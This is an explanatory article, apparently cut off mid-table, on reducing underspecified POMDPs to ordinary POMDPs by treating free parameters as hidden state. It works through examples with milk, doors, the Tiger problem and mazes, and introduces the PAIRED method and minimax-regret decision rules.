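# Reducing an underspecified POMDP to an ordinary POMDP by making its free parameters part of the hidden state

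## POMDPs and environments with free parameters

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting on a changing world that it cannot fully see. Engineers use POMDPs for robots with limited sensors. They are also a common setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An underspecified POMDP (UPOMDP) is a POMDP in which the designer leaves some features open, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a floor.

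A standard construction turns an underspecified POMDP (UPOMDP) into an ordinary POMDP by making its free parameters part of the hidden state. The construction is sound and simple, but an ordinary POMDP needs a probability distribution over its hidden state, and a UPOMDP doesn't include one for its free parameters. Researchers must either supply that distribution or find a way to choose a policy without it, and several lines of research differ mainly in how they do this.

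### States, actions and rewards

A carton of milk in a fridge is either fresh or sour each morning, and its owner can drink some, leave it alone or replace it. Overnight, a fresh carton turns sour with probability 0.2, while a sour one stays sour. A replacement is fresh the next morning. The reward is 1 for drinking fresh milk, −5 for drinking sour milk and −1 for replacing the carton.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), provided the owner can see which condition the milk is in. Its parts have standard names:

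- The *state* $s$ is everything about the present that bears on the future, here just "fresh" or "sour".
- The *transition function* $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the state becomes $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that nothing further back matters: once the owner knows that the milk is fresh, its age adds nothing.
- The *reward* $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the payoff for a step.
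- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a good glass of milk a week from now counts for about 0.48 of one today.

The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its *expected return* over $H$ steps averages over all the chance in the world and in the policy itself:

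$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

Most milk cartons don't show whether the milk has turned, so the owner has to sniff it. Suppose sour milk smells off nine times in ten and fresh milk one time in ten. Adding a set $O$ of *observations* (smells fine, smells off) and an *observation function* $\mathcal{I}(o \mid s)$ with those probabilities turns the MDP into a POMDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that the MDP is the special case in which each state has its own observation. This would be the case if the carton had a strip that changed colour when the milk turned, and a policy could then be a two-line table: drink when fresh, replace when sour.

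Losing sight of the state changes what a good policy looks like. Two off smells on successive mornings are better evidence than one, so a policy that reacts only to today's sniff wastes information. The agent needs a *history-dependent policy*, which sets the probability of each action from all the observations and actions so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the example of a self-driving car. The car can't get complete, real-time information about an entire city, so it relies on cameras and other sensors, whose readings at one moment don't determine what happens next. Researchers often handle this with a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

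### Beliefs, and where they start

A history grows without limit, but the agent can compress it. A *belief* $b_t$ is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has seen and done up to time $t$. After action $a_t$ and the new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s')=\frac{\mathcal{I}(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''}\mathcal{I}(o_{t+1}\mid s'')\sum_{s}\mathcal{T}(s''\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}.$$

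The inner sum applies the transition function to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor in front weights each state's predicted probability by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. To maximize expected return, an agent needs to keep only the updated belief and, if the episode has a fixed length, the number of steps left.

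In the milk example, the owner puts the chance that the milk is sour at 0.1 in the evening and leaves it alone. By morning, the predicted chance is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. The carton smells off. Sour milk accounts for $0.28 \times 0.9 = 0.252$ of the probability of that smell and fresh milk for $0.72 \times 0.1 = 0.072$, so the new belief in "sour" is $0.252/0.324$, or about 0.78.

A housemate back from a holiday, who would have put the chance that the milk was sour in the evening at 0.5, gets 0.93 from the same sniff. Somebody with no starting figure gets only a range, from 0.69 (if the milk was certainly fresh in the evening) to 1 (if it was certainly sour). Later sniffs may narrow the range, but the formula always takes $b_t$ as an input, so the first belief requires an *initial distribution* $\rho_0$ over states, from which we get $b_0(s) \propto \mathcal{I}(o_0 \mid s)\,\rho_0(s)$.

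Papers differ on where they specify the initial state distribution. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it, as $\rho_0$, in its definitions of the MDP and the POMDP. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) defines the POMDP first and then adds an initial distribution $b_1$ as a separate argument. Either way, calculating beliefs requires this distribution. For one well-understood environment, specifying it is routine because the engineer knows where the robot starts.

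### Leaving parameters open

The UPOMDP comes from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They write a POMDP as an ordered list, or tuple, of seven parts, $\langle A, O, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma\rangle$, with $A$ for the set of actions and $S$ for the set of states, and a UPOMDP as

$$\mathcal{M}=\langle A, O, \Theta, S^{\mathcal{M}}, \mathcal{T}^{\mathcal{M}}, \mathcal{I}^{\mathcal{M}}, \mathcal{R}^{\mathcal{M}}, \gamma\rangle.$$

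They say the only difference is the set $\Theta$ of *free parameters*. The transition function takes a value $\theta$ from this set as an additional input, so it becomes $\mathcal{T}^{\mathcal{M}}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$, where $\Delta(S)$ is the set of all probability distributions over $S$. Neither tuple includes an initial distribution.

The milk problem becomes a UPOMDP if nobody knows how cold the fridge is. The overnight chance of souring, previously 0.2, is then a free parameter $\theta$ that can take any value from 0 to 1. Setting $\theta = 0.2$ gives back the original POMDP. In general, fixing $\theta$ yields a fully specified environment $\mathcal{M}_\theta$, called a *level*, a term from video games. Both the expected return $U_\theta(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^{\star}_\theta$ depend on the level.

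Mazes are the usual example. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), the level determines where the goal and obstacles are, while the rules of movement and the reward function stay the same across levels. The agent sees only its surroundings, so it has to search for the goal. $\Theta$ is huge even for a toy maze. On a five-by-five grid, the agent can start on any of 25 squares, the goal can be on any of the other 24, and each of the remaining 23 may or may not hold a wall. That makes about five billion levels, many of which have no route to the goal.

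One wrinkle in the 2020 definition is easy to overlook. Dennis and colleagues write the observation function as $\mathcal{I}: S \to O$ and the reward as $\mathcal{R}: S \to \mathbb{R}$, with no $\theta$ in either. Taken literally, this means that an agent can see a wall, or collect a reward at the goal, only if the state itself records where the wall and the goal are. Beukman and colleagues make room for that by drawing the initial state from a distribution that depends on the level, $P_0: \Theta \to \Delta(S)$, so the map can be part of the state from the first moment. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, instead let $\theta$ act directly on rewards, transitions and observations, and view a UPOMDP simply as a set of POMDPs. For mazes the choice makes no practical difference. (A similar trick covers the random sniff, which a deterministic $\mathcal{I}: S \to O$ seems to rule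 out: make the smell part of the state, and let the observation function read it off.)

Designers leave parameters free mostly because it is hard to specify them realistically. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer can easily list what may vary, namely the positions of the objects, without knowing how objects typically lie in a real bin. Listing every edge case may be impossible, and even a developer who knew them all could need a great deal of time to turn them into a distribution. Guessing is also risky because learned policies often fail outside the narrow range of conditions they trained on, a problem that Sygkounas and colleagues also start from. Dennis and colleagues therefore ask the developer only for the underspecified environment and have an algorithm generate the training levels, an approach they call *unsupervised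 environment design*. They concede that it may be unnecessary where the designer has an accurate model of the test environment, as in many games.

### Once per episode, or at every step

Papers differ on how long a value of $\theta$ lasts. In the 2020 definition, the free parameters may be "distinct at each time step", illustrated by an extra force on a simulated robot that may change at every step. A setting of the environment is then a sequence $\vec{\theta} = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1}) \in \Theta^H$. The paper's experiments include both parameters that are fixed before a run and parameters that can change during it. For the mazes, a learned builder places the agent, the goal and the obstacles one after another before the agent takes its first step. For a simulated hopping robot, the builder applies additional torques to the joints at each step of the run.

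Many later papers hold $\theta$ fixed for the episode. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) use one $\theta$ per level, which governs both the initial state and every transition. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) states more explicitly that the parameter may vary between episodes but that a single value governs each trajectory. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) restates the 2020 tuple but has the parameters change with each new environment, whereas the original has them change with each time step.

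Samvelyan keeps the older wording, in which the free parameters may vary at each time step, although his own example, the track in a racing game, presumably stays fixed while the car drives round it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer recent case. It formally uses the per-episode definition, with one $\theta$ for each level, but its method, DEGen, starts from an empty level and generates each part only when the learning agent comes to observe it, so the generator is still choosing parts of $\theta$ while the episode runs.

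Whether the difference matters depends on what information can influence the later choices. If someone picks the whole sequence $\vec{\theta}$ before the episode begins, little changes. The sequence is then a single parameter from the larger set $\Theta^H$, and a clock in the state determines which entry the transition function uses at each step. Fixing one parameter for the whole episode is the special case of a constant sequence.

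A single hidden value of $\theta$ no longer describes the agent's situation if the generator reacts to the agent. Suppose that exactly one of two corridors is blocked, and that the generator chooses which only after the agent has entered one. The generator is then an opponent that can make every first guess wrong. No fixed maze can do this, because either "left first" or "right first" is correct. Below, $\theta$ stays fixed throughout each episode.

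### What the tuple does not contain

A UPOMDP has no probability distribution over $\Theta$. Several of the newer definitions include a distribution over the initial state within level $\theta$, which Mead and colleagues write as $\rho_0^{\theta}$ and Cho and colleagues write as $P_0(\theta)$. This notation is easy to mistake for a distribution over levels, but it only describes where the agent starts in a given maze, not how likely that maze is.

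So an agent that tries to form a belief about $\theta$ gets stuck just as the owner of the milk did. Suppose the overnight chance of souring is 0.1 in a colder fridge and 0.5 in a warmer one, and a carton known to be fresh in the evening is known to be sour by morning. That outcome is five times as probable in the warmer fridge, so it multiplies the odds on the warmer fridge by five, but the agent can't compute the new odds without knowing the old ones.

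The tuple also lacks a rule for ranking policies that do well on different levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* states the goal as a policy that performs optimally across all environments, which is fine when such a policy exists. Beukman and colleagues have a small example where it does not. In two T-shaped mazes the agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right. The goal is at the left end in one maze and at the right end in the other, and the agent sees nothing that would tell them apart. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

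| Policy | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 1 | −1 |
| Always turn right | −1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a policy's *value vector*, which lists its expected return on each level. No row is at least as good as another in both columns, so the table alone does not determine which policy is best. If the goal is on the left with probability $p$, turning left has an expected return of $2p-1$ and turning right has $1-2p$. Turning left is better when $p$ exceeds one half, and flipping a coin is never better than the better of the two. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* cites the corresponding general result that, when rewards are averaged over an infinite run and the initial distribution is given, allowing an agent to randomize does not change the value of a POMDP.

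Without $p$, the coin looks better because it is the only one of the three policies whose expected payoff is never negative. Whether that should count in its favour depends on one's attitude to ignorance, and Dennis and colleagues treat the question this way. They define a *decision rule* as a method for choosing a policy given an underspecified environment, which amounts to an ordering over policies. Many such orderings are compatible with the same UPOMDP, including some that rank the coin first and some that rank it last.

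## Making the free parameters part of the hidden state

An agent in a UPOMDP doesn't know which level it is on. A POMDP already has a place for facts that matter to the future and that the agent can't see, namely the hidden state, so the natural move is to record $\theta$ there too. Take the fridge of unknown temperature, in which a fresh carton turns sour overnight with probability 0.1 (the colder setting) or 0.5 (the warmer one). The milk's two conditions become four states. If the owner leaves the carton alone, they change overnight with these probabilities:

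| Tonight | Fresh, colder | Sour, colder | Fresh, warmer | Sour, warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, colder | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sour, colder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh, warmer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sour, warmer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The milk can go sour, but the fridge's setting never changes, so every transition probability between "colder" and "warmer" states is zero. The owner still observes only the milk's smell.

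### The construction

In its most general form, a UPOMDP lets $\theta$ affect everything except the sets of possible actions and observations. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. Their transitions, observations, rewards and initial state distribution all depend on $\theta$, which the agent can't see but may be able to infer by acting. Narrower definitions are special cases. Cho and colleagues use the same observation and reward functions on all levels, while in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) the level affects the rewards, the transitions and the initial state.

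Suppose that $S$ and $\Theta$ are finite, and write $\rho_\theta(s)$ for the probability that level $\theta$ starts in state $s$. The reduced POMDP keeps the actions, the observations, the discount factor and the horizon. Its states are the pairs $(s,\theta)$ in $S\times\Theta$, and the rest is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\bar{\mathcal T}\big((s',\theta')\mid(s,\theta),a\big)&=\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\,\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta],\\
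\bar{\mathcal I}\big(o\mid(s,\theta)\big)&=\mathcal I(o\mid s,\theta),\\
\bar{\mathcal R}\big((s,\theta),a\big)&=\mathcal R(s,a,\theta),\\
\bar\rho_\mu(s,\theta)&=\mu(\theta)\,\rho_\theta(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor $\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta]$ equals 1 when the two values agree and 0 otherwise, so $\theta$ stays constant. In the last line, $\mu$ is a prior over $\Theta$. To simulate an episode, one draws $\theta$ from $\mu$, draws a starting state from $\rho_\theta$, and then runs level $\theta$ as usual.

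Most papers give this construction only a line or two. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016) prove in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* that a collection of MDPs indexed by a hidden parameter is equivalent to a restricted kind of POMDP. They call one half of the proof easy, and that half treats the parameter as part of the state. Bordais and Raskin (2026) write out the construction in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* for levels on which the agent can see $s$, so the observation function returns $s$, the first element of the pair.

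Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate version in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Each of their environments begins in a dummy state with a single available action, and taking it draws the real starting state. The initial belief is then a distribution over environments only, which is convenient because they let an adversary choose it. The dummy step delays every reward by one step, so they divide the rewards by $\gamma$ to cancel the extra discounting. They also call underspecified POMDPs equivalent to their model, a finite set of POMDPs with common states, actions and observations. That is right if $\Theta$ is finite and $\theta$ stays fixed for the whole episode, though the 2020 definition requires neither.

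The UPOMDP supplies everything on the right-hand side of the four equations except $\mu$. Bordais and Raskin point out in a footnote that a POMDP always has an initial belief, so a model without a distribution over environments is not a special kind of POMDP. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their model in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. A UPOMDP therefore reduces to a family of POMDPs rather than a single POMDP, with one for each $\mu$, and these differ only in their initial beliefs.

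Once somebody supplies $\mu$, the milk's owner can do the calculation that was impossible before. If the fridge is on the warmer setting with probability 0.2, and a carton known to be fresh in the evening is known to be sour by morning, the probability of the warmer setting rises to $0.2\times0.5/(0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.1)$, or about 0.56. For a housemate who started at 0.5, it rises to about 0.83.

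### Equal returns on every level

If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one level $\theta$, so that the reduced POMDP always starts there, then every history-dependent policy $\pi$ has the same expected return in the reduced POMDP as on $\theta$ itself. The proof tracks one quantity as the history grows.

Write $h$ for the history $(o_0,a_0,\dots,o_t)$. Let $p_t(s,h)$ be the probability, on level $\theta$, that the history up to time $t$ is $h$ and the current state is $s$. Let $\bar p_t(s,\theta',h)$ be the probability, in the reduced POMDP, of the same history together with the hidden pair $(s,\theta')$. The claim is that for every $t$

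$$\bar p_t(s,\theta',h)=p_t(s,h)\,\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta].$$

At $t=0$ the history is $o_0$, so the level has $p_0(s,o_0)=\rho_\theta(s)\,\mathcal I(o_0\mid s,\theta)$. The reduced POMDP assigns the same probability to the pair $(s,\theta)$. It assigns zero to every pair with a different parameter, because it cannot start there.

Now suppose that the claim holds at time $t$, and let the agent take action $a$ and then observe $o$. On the level,

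$$p_{t+1}(s',hao)=\mathcal I(o\mid s',\theta)\,\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\,p_t(s,h).$$

In the reduced POMDP,

$$\bar p_{t+1}(s',\theta',hao)=\mathcal I(o\mid s',\theta')\,\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{s,\theta''}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\theta'')\,\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta'']\,\bar p_t(s,\theta'',h).$$

By assumption, only the terms with $\theta''=\theta$ are nonzero, and the indicator makes the expression zero unless $\theta'=\theta$. When $\theta'=\theta$, the expression reduces to the formula for the level. So the claim holds at $t+1$, and by induction at every step.

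The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $p_t(s,h)\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\mathcal R(s,a,\theta)$ over all $h$, $s$ and $a$, so it is the same in both models. Discounting these rewards and summing them over the steps therefore gives equal expected returns. If the horizon is infinite, $\gamma<1$ and rewards are bounded, the rewards after step $H$ contribute at most a constant times $\gamma^H$, which goes to zero as $H$ grows, so the expected returns are still equal.

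For a general $\mu$, the initial distribution is a weighted average of the single-level ones, and the expected return is the same weighted average:

$$\bar U_\mu(\pi)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\mu(\theta)\,U_\theta(\pi).$$

This is the dot product of the prior with the policy's value vector. Bordais and Raskin use the same formula for the probability of winning a game whose rules depend on an unknown environment.

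The proof shows that the reduction preserves more than this average. A policy for the UPOMDP or the reduced POMDP is a function from histories to action probabilities, and the two models have the same possible histories, so they have the same policies. Each policy therefore has the same value vector in both models, and the set of achievable value vectors is also the same. This set does not depend on $\mu$, which only weights the entries of each vector. Any decision rule that uses only value vectors, with or without a prior, ranks the policies identically in the two models. The reduction also preserves regret, because the best achievable return on a level is the largest entry that any policy has for that level.

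Solvers for ordinary POMDPs work with a closely related object. Bovy and colleagues describe it in the 2025 paper: an *α-vector* lists, for one deterministic policy, the expected return from each possible hidden starting state. In the reduced POMDP it has an entry for every pair $(s,\theta)$. Averaging those entries over $\rho_\theta$ gives the value vector:

$$U_\theta(\pi)=\sum_s\rho_\theta(s)\,\alpha_\pi(s,\theta).$$

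A finite-horizon solver can compute the α-vectors before anyone has chosen $\mu$. The best return for a given prior is then the largest of the resulting dot products.

Randomized policies can have value vectors between those of deterministic policies. If an agent tosses a weighted coin before the episode to choose between two policies, its value vector is the weighted average of theirs. Bovy and colleagues (2026) cite a standard theorem that, for a finite horizon, every such lottery over policies has an equivalent policy that randomizes one action at a time. This policy produces the same probabilities in every POMDP, and hence on every level, so the earlier definition of a history-dependent policy already covers these lotteries.

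### Two doors

A small example shows what $\mu$ does. A prize is behind either the left door ($\theta=L$) or the right door ($\theta=R$), and it is larger if it is behind the left one. The agent gets no clue and has one move, which is to open either door or to leave and collect 3 for certain. The reduced POMDP has two hidden states, and its prior is a single number $b$, the probability of $L$.

| Policy | Return if $\theta=L$ | Return if $\theta=R$ | Expected return under $b$ |
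|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | $10b$ |
| Right | 0 | 4 | $4(1-b)$ |
| Leave | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two middle columns are the value vectors. The best achievable return is

$$V^\star(b)=\max\{10b,\;4(1-b),\;3\}.$$

"Right" is best while $b$ is below 0.25, and "left" is best once $b$ exceeds 0.3. Between those values "leave" is best. At $b=0.28$, for example, it is worth 3, while the left door is worth 2.8 and the right door 2.88. The value of each policy is a straight line in $b$, so $V^\star$ is convex and made of straight pieces, here a falling one, a short flat one and a steep rising one. Without the option to leave, the two sloping lines would meet at $b=2/7$, at a height of about 2.86, so "leave" raises the lowest point of the curve by about 0.14. As in the T-shaped mazes, tossing a coin to choose between policies does not improve on the best policy at any given $b$.

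The best policy is sensitive to the prior because the window for leaving is only 0.05 wide, but the best value is much less sensitive. Bordais and Raskin prove that, for winning probabilities, the best values under two priors $\mu$ and $\nu$ differ by at most $\tfrac12\sum_\theta|\mu(\theta)-\nu(\theta)|$. For returns that span a range of width $D$, the same argument gives $D$ times that bound. In the door example $D=10$, so an error of 0.01 in $b$ changes $V^\star$ by at most 0.1.

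The policy, however, can change abruptly as $b$ changes. An agent that believes $b=0.31$ when the true value is 0.24 opens the left door, which has an expected reward of 2.4, although the right door's is 3.04. If $b$ is unspecified, the choice of door depends on the decision rule.

Chen and colleagues use a harsher pair of doors, adapted from a classic POMDP called Tiger. A tiger is behind one door. Opening that door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent may first listen, for a reward of −1, and get a report of the tiger's position that is correct with probability 0.85. At even odds, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. After one report, opening the door more likely to be safe still has an expected reward of −6.5. Two reports that agree raise the agent's confidence to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening that door to about 6.7, while two that disagree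 return the agent to even odds. The tiger doesn't move during the episode, so its position is a hidden parameter like any other, but the agent now has to keep track of the reports to act well.

### Keeping θ out of the policy's inputs

The proof depends on the factor $\pi(a\mid h)$ being the same in both models, and this fails if the policy can read $\theta$ directly. An agent that knew which door hid the prize would have the value vector $(10,4)$ and an expected return of $4+6b$. At $b=0.28$ that is 5.68, nearly twice what any policy that depends only on the history can achieve. Accidentally leaving a level number in the agent's inputs could reveal $\theta$ in this way. If the agent is supposed to know $\theta$, the observation function should include it, so that $\theta$ is part of the history in both models and the proof applies.

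All levels must also have the same actions and the same possible observations, or a single policy wouldn't be defined on all of them. If an action exists only on some levels, we can easily add it to the others and give it no effect there.

### Memory when the agent sees the state

Suppose every level is an MDP, so that the agent sees $s$ exactly. If it knew $\theta$, it could act well by looking only at the current state and the number of steps left. In the reduced POMDP it still sees $s$, but $\theta$ stays hidden, and earlier states contain evidence about it.

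Bordais and Raskin illustrate this with a deck of three cards, two of one type and one of the other. The player doesn't know which type is doubled, and wins by naming it. Each draw shows a card and leaves the composition of the deck unchanged. The visible state is the last card drawn. A player who already knew the composition would gain nothing from drawing.

Suppose the player sees exactly three cards before guessing, and both decks are equally likely. Naming the last card wins with probability 2/3, the chance that any given draw shows the doubled type. Naming the type that came up more often wins with probability $20/27$, or about 0.74. The two methods give different answers after, for example, two draws of type 1 and then one of type 2. Drawing more cards can bring the chance of winning by counting as close to 1 as desired, but the chance of winning by naming the last card stays at 2/3.

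Seeing $s$ does make the bookkeeping lighter. The belief only has to cover $\Theta$, and after a move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ it becomes

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta}b(\vartheta)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\vartheta)}.$$

In Bordais and Raskin's worked example, the player starts with a probability of 3/4 that type 2 is the double. Drawing a type 2 card raises it to 6/7, and drawing a type 1 card lowers it to 3/5.

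They measure the player's uncertainty by entropy, which is largest when all possibilities are equally likely, and build their analysis on the fact that it doesn't increase when the environment is fixed. This holds only on average. A draw that moves the probability from 3/4 to 3/5 leaves the player less sure, but averaged over both possible draws, uncertainty about a constant $\theta$ can't grow, and a player who has identified the deck never becomes unsure of it. They also prove a converse, that any POMDP whose belief entropy never increases can be rewritten as a set of MDPs with a hidden, fixed environment and a prior, although the rewritten model may be exponentially larger.

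Some features of the levels do carry over to the reduced POMDP. If no level gives any observations, neither does the reduced POMDP, and if all levels have deterministic transitions and observations, so does the reduced POMDP. Bovy and colleagues call classes of POMDPs defined by such features *closed under hidden mixtures*. Full observability doesn't carry over, and losing it can make the problem much harder to solve. A finite-horizon MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but according to the same 2026 paper, finding a history-dependent policy with the best worst-case return over several MDPs is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and computer scientists don't expect such problems to have fast algorithms.

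The problem remains that hard even if the MDPs have identical dynamics and rewards and differ only in the state labels the agent sees. An agent that sees the label "room 3" may still not know which room it refers to. Bovy and colleagues proved this result for the worst case over environments, with no prior, so it doesn't directly measure the difficulty of the reduced POMDP for a given $\mu$.

### How many states

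The reduced POMDP has $|S|\,|\Theta|$ states, which is two in the doors example and four in the milk example. Most entries in its transition table are zero because $\theta$ never changes, but a general belief still needs a probability for every pair $(s, \theta)$.

For mazes the count explodes. The mazes in Dennis and colleagues' experiments have 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. Once the builder has placed the agent and the goal, 167 tiles remain for its 50 wall placements, and the number of ways to put 50 walls on them is

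$$\binom{167}{50}\approx1.2\times10^{43}.$$

A placement on an occupied tile does nothing, so a maze can also have fewer than 50 walls. Including those mazes and all positions for the agent and the goal gives about $6\times10^{47}$ levels. Within a level, the agent can be on any free tile and face any of four directions, which multiplies the count by up to 676, to roughly $4\times10^{50}$ states.

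Chen and colleagues report good results on problems with a constant hidden parameter and up to $10^{20}$ states, using a planner that searches forward from the current belief instead of covering all beliefs in advance. The maze has about $10^{30}$ times as many states as the largest of these problems, which is too many for any computer to list, so it can't be solved by working through every state.

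For mazes, then, the construction serves as a definition of a good policy under $\mu$. The formula for $\bar U_\mu(\pi)$ also shows how to estimate a policy's return without writing down the state space, by drawing levels from $\mu$, running the policy on each, and averaging the returns. Reinforcement learning needs little more than that. The agents of Dennis and colleagues see a window of five by five tiles and use a recurrent network to carry a memory of 256 numbers from step to step. This memory is a rough substitute for a belief over $10^{47}$ mazes, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find the best policy of this kind.

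The maze also shows how easily a designer can choose a $\mu$ without noticing, because "uniformly at random" can describe more than one distribution over mazes. If the designer draws the 50 wall placements independently and uniformly, and repeats do nothing, the distribution is uniform over sequences of placements and the average maze has about 43 walls. If the designer instead draws uniformly from all distinct mazes with at most 50 walls, the average is a little over 49, because the fullest mazes are by far the most numerous.

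### Parameters that change during the episode

So far $\theta$ has been constant. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) distinguishes such static parameters from those that evolve by an outside process and those that the agent's decisions influence.

Take the outside process first, and suppose that nothing is known about it except that the agent's play has no effect on it. With the whole sequence $\vec\theta$ as the single parameter and a clock $t$, as described earlier, the hidden state is $(s,\vec\theta,t)$:

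$$(s,\vec\theta,t)\;\longrightarrow\;(s',\vec\theta,t+1)\quad\text{with probability}\quad\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a,\theta_t).$$

The sequence stays constant and only the clock advances, so the induction still works with $\vec\theta$ in place of $\theta$. The prior is now a distribution over $\Theta^H$, and the number of states is $|S|\cdot H\cdot|\Theta|^H$. If the fridge may be on either setting on each of 30 nights, there are about a billion sequences, and the milk problem grows from four states to 64 billion.

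This happens because we assume nothing about how the parameter changes. Suppose instead that the fridge keeps its setting from one night to the next with probability 0.95. The pair $(s,\theta_t)$ can then serve as the hidden state, with $\theta_t$ changing according to that rule, and four states are enough. But somebody has to supply the rule as well. Deterministic change, which Chen and colleagues include in their model, is also easier to handle, because the starting value and the history fix every later value and only the starting value is uncertain.

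A stored sequence can also represent the original version of Tiger, in which the game resets after each opening and the tiger goes behind either door with equal probability. Chen and colleagues exclude this version from their model because the tiger's position no longer stays constant or changes predictably. But if the episode has a fixed length, the whole list of positions can be drawn in advance, with a counter that moves to the next entry each time the agent opens a door. The agent determines when the next position takes effect but can't influence what it is. The list stays constant, but the number of possible lists, and therefore of hidden states, again grows exponentially with the number of steps.

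The hopping robot of Dennis and colleagues also fits this pattern. An adversary chooses the changing torques on the robot's joints, with only the time step as input. It can't react to how the robot is moving within an episode, so its choices amount to a distribution over fixed sequences of torques.

It is harmless for the agent to influence a free parameter if the influence follows a known rule. If the owner's habit of leaving the fridge door open warms the fridge, the temperature is a part of the hidden state that actions affect, which POMDPs routinely handle. The environment can also draw parts of a level only when the agent first sees them, as long as the draws follow one joint distribution over complete levels whatever route the agent takes. Similarly, a card player can't tell whether the dealer fixed the order of the deck in advance or picks a random remaining card each time.

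The stored sequence fails when someone chooses the parameters in response to the agent's actions. In the earlier two-corridor example, a generator that sets the layout after the agent moves can keep the success rate of first attempts at zero. Under any $\mu$ over fixed layouts, one of the corridors is open with probability at least one half, and an agent that tries it first succeeds at least that often. No choice of $\mu$ therefore makes the reduced POMDP match this generator.

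The accurate model here is a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, which Bovy and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. In this two-player game, one player sees only observations, while the other sees the full state and can act on it at every step. This difference also affects how hard it is to compute a good policy. In the 2026 paper, they prove that with deterministic dynamics and a finite horizon, guarding against an adversary who picks the environment once is NP-complete, so a proposed solution can at least be checked quickly. The corresponding problem for one-sided games with deterministic dynamics is PSPACE-complete.

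One could try to save the construction by letting $\theta$ be the generator's entire plan, a list of its responses to everything the agent might do. This is formally allowed because the plan is fixed before play starts. In the corridor example there are only four plans, since the generator has two possible responses to each of two first moves. One of these plans is to block whichever corridor the agent enters. In general, however, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible histories, which itself grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The prior $\mu$ also becomes a forecast of how an opponent will play, and a sensible forecast depends on what the opponent wants and what it expects the agent to do.

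## PAIRED: choosing a policy when there is no prior

A designer who can't supply $\mu$ still has to train the agent on some levels, and every method of picking those levels favours some policies over others. Dennis and colleagues noticed that common training methods match rules that decision theorists had already proposed for choosing without probabilities. They built a new method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), around one of those rules.

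### Three decision rules

*Domain randomization* draws the free parameters uniformly at random for each episode. An agent that maximizes its average return over these draws follows the *principle of insufficient reason*. Under this principle, usually credited to Laplace, all possibilities are treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them.

*Minimax training* adds an adversary that chooses levels to minimize the agent's return. It aims to follow the statistician Abraham Wald's *maximin* rule, which is to choose the policy with the best worst-case return. But the adversary can wall off the goal, so that every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing.

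PAIRED aims at *minimax regret*, a rule from Leonard Savage. A policy's regret on a level is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own return, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret across levels is smallest. A level with a walled-off goal produces no regret because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that seeks regret gains nothing by creating such a level.

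The three rules disagree about the two doors described earlier:

| Policy | Return, prize left | Return, prize right | Regret, prize left | Regret, prize right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
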